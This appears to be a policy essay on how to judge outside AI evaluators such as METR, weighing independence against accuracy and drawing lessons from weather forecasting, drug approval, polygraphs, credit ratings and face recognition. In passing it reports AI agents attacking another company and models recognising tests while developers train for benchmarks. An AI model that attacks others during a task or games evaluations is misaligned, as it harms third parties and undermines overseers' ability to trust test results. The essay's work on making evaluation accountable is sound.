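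The November assessment covered a more sensitive subject, since competitors would want to know how Anthropic speeds up its research. Closer access can make an evaluator better informed but leave readers with less they can check. Readers then have to rely on the evaluator's reputation, so the argument over METR's ties matters more for this assessment than for one anyone could reproduce.

### Independence and accuracy

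Choosing an independent evaluator protects an official's reputation. If an official picks METR and it misses something, journalists will write about the marriage and the shared research centre. They would have no such story about an unconnected contractor that missed the same thing, so the contractor is the safer choice for the official even if ties have never changed a verdict.

An evaluator's ties to a developer may well change its verdicts. An evaluator who likes the people under examination, or needs them to grant access again next year, will probably make more mistakes in their favour than against them, and these mistakes don't cancel out over many evaluations. When an evaluator has no track record, its independence is one of the few clues to how accurate it will be, so an official who asks about ties may be asking about accuracy in the only way available.

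How much accuracy an institution should give up for independence depends on the size of the bias. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A skilled evaluator with no ties to the company objects to 90% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. A second is equally skilled but has friends at the company and withholds half its objections, so it reports objections to 45% of unsafe models and 2.5% of safe ones. A third has no ties but is less skilled, and objects to 60% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones.

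| Evaluator | Chance the model is unsafe if the evaluator clears it | Chance it is unsafe if the evaluator objects |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, no ties | 10% | 95% |
| Skilled, friendly ties | 36% | 95% |
| Less skilled, no ties | 33% | 75% |

The ties make the skilled evaluator's approval far less reassuring, but its objections remain just as informative. Replacing it with the less skilled outsider barely improves the value of an approval and makes objections less reliable. But the outsider objects to 60 of every 100 unsafe models, compared with only 45 for the skilled evaluator with ties. If every objection blocks a release, the outsider prevents more harm but also blocks 20% of safe models instead of 2.5%. An institution that fears a dangerous release much more than a needless delay could reasonably prefer the outsider.

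The answer changes if the bias is weaker. If the friendly expert withheld only a tenth of its objections, it would still object to 81% of unsafe models, and a model it approved would have a 17% chance of being unsafe. Nobody in the dispute estimated how large METR's bias might be.

It is unclear which way METR would be biased. Friendship with company staff should make an evaluator lenient, but critics of effective altruism fear that the movement makes evaluators alarmist. People worried about leniency may therefore see METR's finding that Anthropic may have crossed its early-warning threshold as courageous, while those worried about alarmism would have expected it. Anthropic's interest in the finding is also mixed, because it contradicted what the company had told the public but supported its chief executive's argument that AI development should slow down. A reader who suspects METR of both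 biases can't correct for them just by treating its warnings as stronger or weaker than they look.

Requiring evaluators to be completely independent could also exclude the people best able to find faults, because many of those who understand frontier models have worked at a frontier laboratory or know people who work at one. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a test is repeatable, a second evaluator with different ties can run it again. If two evaluators disagree about the same model, at least one is wrong, and readers can see which findings need checking.

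### What a track record would contain

METR has published a dated list of its reviews and pre-release evaluations, which would be a good starting point for a record. But the list doesn't show whether those evaluations were accurate, and some early entries were never meant as audits. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said people should not regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because those exercises were informal pilots.

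A proper record would give each conclusion in a form that can be scored later, preferably as a probability with a date. METR's judgements that a risk was "low" and that it was "plausible" a threshold had been crossed are too vague to score, as was the wording of the intelligence reports. The record would also include the model version, what the evaluator was allowed to see, whether redactions removed anything important, and what later happened, including harms the evaluator missed and false alarms.

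Each entry should also include the developer's own estimate from the same time. If the developer was right just as often, the outside evaluator added credibility but no accuracy. The disagreement over Anthropic's threshold would be a useful entry if later evidence settles it.

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside four companies, including OpenAI. A few months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A record of METR's accuracy could already compare its conclusions about OpenAI with that attack, and its conclusions about the other three companies with their own incidents. A few cases would not settle how good METR is, but an official would learn more from them than from the friendships of METR's employees.

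Many important claims can't yet go into such a record. Cotra describes the companies' statements about losing control of AI as too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Claims about vulnerabilities are easier to check, because a developer can reproduce the fault without waiting for anyone to exploit it.

Testing evaluators with planted faults would avoid most of these difficulties. A developer or a government could hide a fault in each of ten systems, mix them with sound ones, and ask evaluators to find the faulty ones without telling them how many there are. An evaluator that finds 90% of such faults would catch at least nine of the ten about 74% of the time, while one that finds 60% would do so less than 5% of the time. A single exercise could separate a very good evaluator from a mediocre one, and the results on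 the sound systems would show how often each raises false alarms.

The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, which is hard to guarantee for behaviour that nobody has seen yet. But the exercise would be open to candidates with no history in AI safety and no connections at the laboratories. Booz Allen or John Carmack could take it alongside METR, and the results would be ready within weeks.

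## Fields in which accuracy came to decide, and what AI evaluation could take from them

If evaluators were tested on AI systems with planted faults, they would learn within weeks whether they could find the faults. Weather forecasters get feedback on their accuracy every day, and weather services use it to choose between methods. Other institutions have kept methods for decades after experts began to doubt them. Comparing these fields suggests when accuracy decides which method an institution uses, but a few cases chosen with their outcomes already known can't prove it.

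### Weather forecasts

In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported that 2,708 of his 2,803 tornado forecasts, or 96.6%, had been right. Critics replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley had forecast a tornado 100 times and been right 28 times, which was impressive for so rare an event, but his overall success rate didn't show this. Meteorologists kept looking for better scores, and in 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published the one now called the Brier score.

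Since 1965 the American weather service has given the public a percentage chance of rain, which anyone can soon check. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet's *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015) reports that forecasts improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast became as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its AI model GraphCast had beaten the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast learned from past weather and did not solve the physical equations that gave older models their scientific standing. In February 2025 the centre began running its own AI model every day alongside the physics-based one, though it was not legally required to. This is close to the kind of switch that would count against the charge that institutions choose methods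 for respectability over accuracy, but the centre kept the old model, and the AI model is also much cheaper to run.

Fear of blame affects even weather forecasts. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine, so the channel had a reason to exaggerate small chances of rain. Daily feedback made the bias easy to find but gave the channel no incentive to correct it.

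### Drug approval

From 1938, American law required drug makers to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it without better evidence. The company seeking approval had given the tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors in what it called a trial. In October 1962, Congress made approval depend on "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of whether a drug worked.

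The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs already on sale. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products, about 31%, to be ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years and seen what happened to their patients, but patients often recover anyway, so doctors couldn't tell whether a drug helped until someone organised a comparison with an untreated group.

Kaur argues that AI evaluation should learn from this history, in which thalidomide and other failures led to powered, pre-registered trials. A powered trial is large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a stated size. Medicine took much longer to adopt such trials than Kaur's brief account suggests, since leading journals began requiring registration only in 2005. Still, the same sample-size calculation applies to AI. Evaluators who want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a model's harm rate from 1% to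 0.5% need about 3,679 prompts for each version. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, their chance is 23%.

Drug trials have also shown how an accurate measurement can mislead. Doctors used to give encainide and flecainide to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. In a later trial that counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The reduction in irregular beats was a poor stand-in for survival. A benchmark score is a stand-in for behaviour in use, and it needs to be checked against that behaviour.

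Drug trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 50,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 6% chance of including even one case. Regulators therefore also collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and heart activity while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy, which screened staff in sensitive jobs this way, asked the National Academies to review the evidence. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found that tests about a specific incident distinguished lies from truth at rates well above chance. The median score in laboratory studies was 0.86 on an index where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But most of the research was of poor quality, and very little of it concerned screening.

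The report showed why screening is so much harder, using the example of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. With an index of 0.90, better than most of the studies found, a test strict enough to catch 8 of the spies would also fail 1,598 innocent people, so only one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. Examiners could set the test to fail only about 40 people, but then it would miss 8 of the 10 spies.

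The department at first proposed to keep its programme, then announced in September 2003 that it would cut the number of people covered from more than 20,000 to roughly 4,500. The evidence therefore had some effect, yet the CIA and the National Security Agency have kept polygraph screening. Legal protection can't be the main reason, because most American courts exclude polygraph evidence. One possible reason is that people confess during the examination, or stay honest because they expect to be examined, and neither benefit requires the machine to detect lies. Another possible reason is that an official who abolished screening would be blamed for the next spy, while a loyal employee who fails can rarely prove the test wrong.

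Feedback also comes late. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

### Credit ratings

Rating agencies have graded corporate bonds for about a century. They publish yearly studies of how many bonds with each grade defaulted, and poorly rated companies do default more often. They had far less history to draw on when they rated securities built from risky mortgages. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the securities it had given that rating in 2006. Some of the downgraded securities still repaid investors in full, but the top rating was supposed to mean that trouble was very unlikely.

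Investors already had reason to doubt the rating agencies, which had called Enron a safe investment until four days before it went bankrupt in December 2001. But since 1975 American regulators had used approved agencies' ratings to decide how much capital securities firms must hold, so firms needed the ratings whether or not they trusted them. The company selling a security also chose and paid the agency that rated it, while investors bore the losses.

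In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, but the same three agencies still dominate the business. Legal standing was therefore not the only reason they stayed in use, and their decent record on ordinary bonds probably helped.

### Face recognition

Face recognition is a field where AI evaluation was both respected and informative. Guha and colleagues describe how NIST has periodically tested face-recognition software since 1994, first prototypes and later commercial products that vendors submit. NIST runs the software on private data, which makes it hard for vendors to tune their products to the test. NIST also knows who is in each photograph, so it can count the errors immediately.

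The tests have tracked progress. NIST reported in 2018 that the best programs failed to find a matching photograph in 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. The tests have also produced results the industry did not want. In December 2019 NIST published tests of 189 programs from 99 developers, and many of the programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Buyers could see which programs had this fault.

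NIST's photographs are mostly mugshots and pictures from visa applications and border crossings, so its results best predict performance on similar images. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a program matched his driving-licence photograph to a dim still from a shop's security camera. The police could learn little from a low error rate on mugshots about how the program would perform on such an image, or how far their own officers would trust the match.

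### What separates the cases

| Field | Outcomes | Feedback | Who holds the outcome data | Who pays for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Daily | Hours or days | The public | The public, and forecasters through their reputation |
| Drug approval | Created by trials | Months or years | Drug makers and the regulator | Patients, and makers that lose the right to sell |
| Face recognition | Created by tests on known faces | Immediate | NIST | People wrongly matched, and vendors that lose sales |
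| Polygraph screening | Very rare | Years, if ever | Security agencies, mostly in secret | Innocent employees and the country |
| Mortgage ratings | Few until the crash | Years, then all at once | Agencies and investors | Investors |

Errors harm someone in every field. The first three differ in that the people who make or sell the product lose something when a test shows it to be poor. The security agencies and the rating agencies could be wrong for years and lose little themselves.

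The table also shows that institutions can create frequent outcomes where these don't occur naturally. Congress and NIST did so by having someone run trials and tests. In both cases respectability then favoured accuracy, because the right to sell or the endorsement of a government laboratory came from doing well in a demanding test.

Weather forecasting has another advantage that isn't in the table, because the weather doesn't react to forecasts. By contrast, banks designed mortgage securities to just reach the top rating, and a spy can practise for a polygraph. AI developers can also train for a benchmark, and models sometimes recognise a test. An AI evaluation will therefore need renewing more often than a rain gauge, even with plenty of outcomes to check it against.

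### AI harms by frequency

How far AI evaluation can follow weather forecasting depends on how often the harm occurs. In a chatbot service with 10 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would happen about 100 times a day, one that occurs once in 10 million would happen about once a day, and one that occurs once in 10 billion would happen about once every three years.

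Someone also has to find the failures. An automated grader that catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day on this service. About one flag in 12 would be real for the failure that happens 100 times a day, and about one in 1,100 for the failure that happens once a day, which is worse than the polygraph's one in 200. Common misbehaviour can therefore be scored much as rain is, but scoring rarer kinds requires people to read many flagged conversations.

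Serious incidents, such as an AI agent attacking another company, are more like the side effects of drugs, which are rare enough that reports need to be pooled. If each of five developers had a 20% chance of such an incident in a given year, each would wait five years on average for one of its own to learn from, while a shared register would record about one a year. If a type of catastrophe has never happened, nobody can choose methods for predicting it by their track record, because there is nothing to score.

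### Predictions scored after release

The most direct reform would be for developers to predict their rates of common misbehaviour before release and later publish the actual rates, much as OpenAI did voluntarily. Kaur wants developers to register harm categories and decision criteria in advance, and uses Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model to show why the details matter. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a harmful response, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. That figure mattered most to users, because they receive individual responses. For predictions to be useful, developers would have to specify what they are counting and use the same grader before and after release.

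Developers would bear most of the cost. They already hold the conversations, but they would have to pay for grading and let an outsider check a sample. The legal risk would probably deter them more than the expense. If a company predicts 10 harmful replies per 100,000 and its model gives a million replies a day, it has put on record that it released the model expecting 100 harmful replies a day. A rival that predicts nothing avoids creating that evidence. Few companies will volunteer such predictions, so a legislature that wanted them would have to require them from every developer, and might have to limit how courts can use predictions made honestly.

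### Expiry dates and several measures at once

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that any measure of AI loses its value once developers optimise for it. They want every major evaluation framework to have a sunset clause, so that a benchmark lapses unless someone shows that it still measures what it is meant to. Warning signs include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, and gains that don't show up in use.

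They call this decay inevitable, which is too strong. NIST's face-recognition tests have informed buyers for three decades because NIST hides its data and keeps revising the tests. But most AI benchmarks are public, and an expiry date makes sense for those.

Deciding whether to renew a test would be difficult. An official could compare ten models' benchmark scores with their later rates of misbehaviour and find a correlation of 0.6, but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. The official would have to renew the test on weak evidence or wait for more models while developers learned to beat it.

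Guha and colleagues point out that academics get credit for a new benchmark but little for running an old one on newer systems, so the regulator would probably have to pay for this repetitive work. It might refuse because of the cost, because companies would complain that the requirements kept changing, or because an expired test with no successor would leave nothing to enforce. It could reduce the risk of a gap in enforcement by keeping an old test in force, with a published warning, until a replacement was ready.

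Gasser and colleagues also want several measures that can be checked against one another instead of a single overall score. Guha and colleagues give a medical example of poor performance hidden by an average. A program that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays scored 0.87 overall, on the same kind of index as the polygraph studies, but only 0.77 on patients without a chest drain, whose collapsed lungs were still untreated and who most needed the program to work.

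Extra measures take time and money, and they make results harder to interpret. Regulators want definite thresholds, and buyers want to compare products at a glance. More measures also give developers more results to choose from when they report. If a new model is no better than the old one, and each of 20 independent measures has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. To prevent selective reporting, developers would have to commit in advance to publishing every result.

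### Monitoring after release

All of these reforms need information about what happens when AI systems are in use. According to Gasser and colleagues, NIST reported in March 2026 that testing before release had become more sophisticated, while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped and lacked validated methods or even agreed terms. NIST divides monitoring into six kinds: how well a system functions, its operation, how people use it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. This division is useful partly because different organizations hold the evidence. For example, a developer can see its model's replies, but only a hospital knows whether a patient was harmed.

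Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, compare current AI testing to clinical trials and argue that AI also needs something like the surveillance that follows a drug's approval. Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, based at Virginia State University, plans to have large panels of people carry out realistic tasks with commercial systems and describe how they used, adapted or abandoned those systems. Sponsoring organisations would share the cost without having to reveal their own data. The panels should show more about ordinary use than a fixed list of prompts can. But recruiting participants and assigning them tasks is still closer to a trial than to surveillance, and for high-stakes risks the tasks would be safe substitutes.

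True surveillance would cost developers and their business customers more money and would somewhat reduce users' privacy. Institutions also have a selfish reason to avoid it. A hospital that doesn't look for harmful answers from its chatbot can say it had no reports, but recording every one would give patients' lawyers evidence. New York's regulator was in a similar position when it relied on complaints about hiring tools and received two. A confidential register analysed by an independent body would weaken this motive, though the public would have to trust that body.

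### Outside assessment and who pays for it

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes eight factors that outside assessment needs to work. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important ways harm arises, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as an example of a scope too narrow to change much. To meet such conditions, developers would have to give assessors access and staff time, and governments would have to pay for supervising the assessors. A company that mainly wants a certificate to show customers has little reason to pay for a broader examination that is more likely to find problems.

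Money can also compromise assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many are small and could come to depend on the companies they assess, much as rating agencies depended on the sellers of securities. Making assessors liable for wrong verdicts would give them a stronger reason to be accurate, but it could also lead them back to the legible audits that critics already complain about. A verdict on whether a developer followed its written procedure is much easier to defend than one on whether its model is safe. In NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, one commenter suggested that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question.

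*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Participating companies would pay for the work through fees but would not choose their auditors. Since participation would be optional, a developer that expects bad findings could stay out unless customers or insurers insisted that it join.

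In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities, so that sellers could no longer choose the agency likely to give them the best rating. The final law required a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board. Opponents had argued that agencies guaranteed a share of the work would have less reason to do it well. A clearinghouse that assigned auditors to AI systems could answer that objection by sending more work to auditors whose past judgments had proved accurate, but someone would first need to record what happened to the systems they approved.
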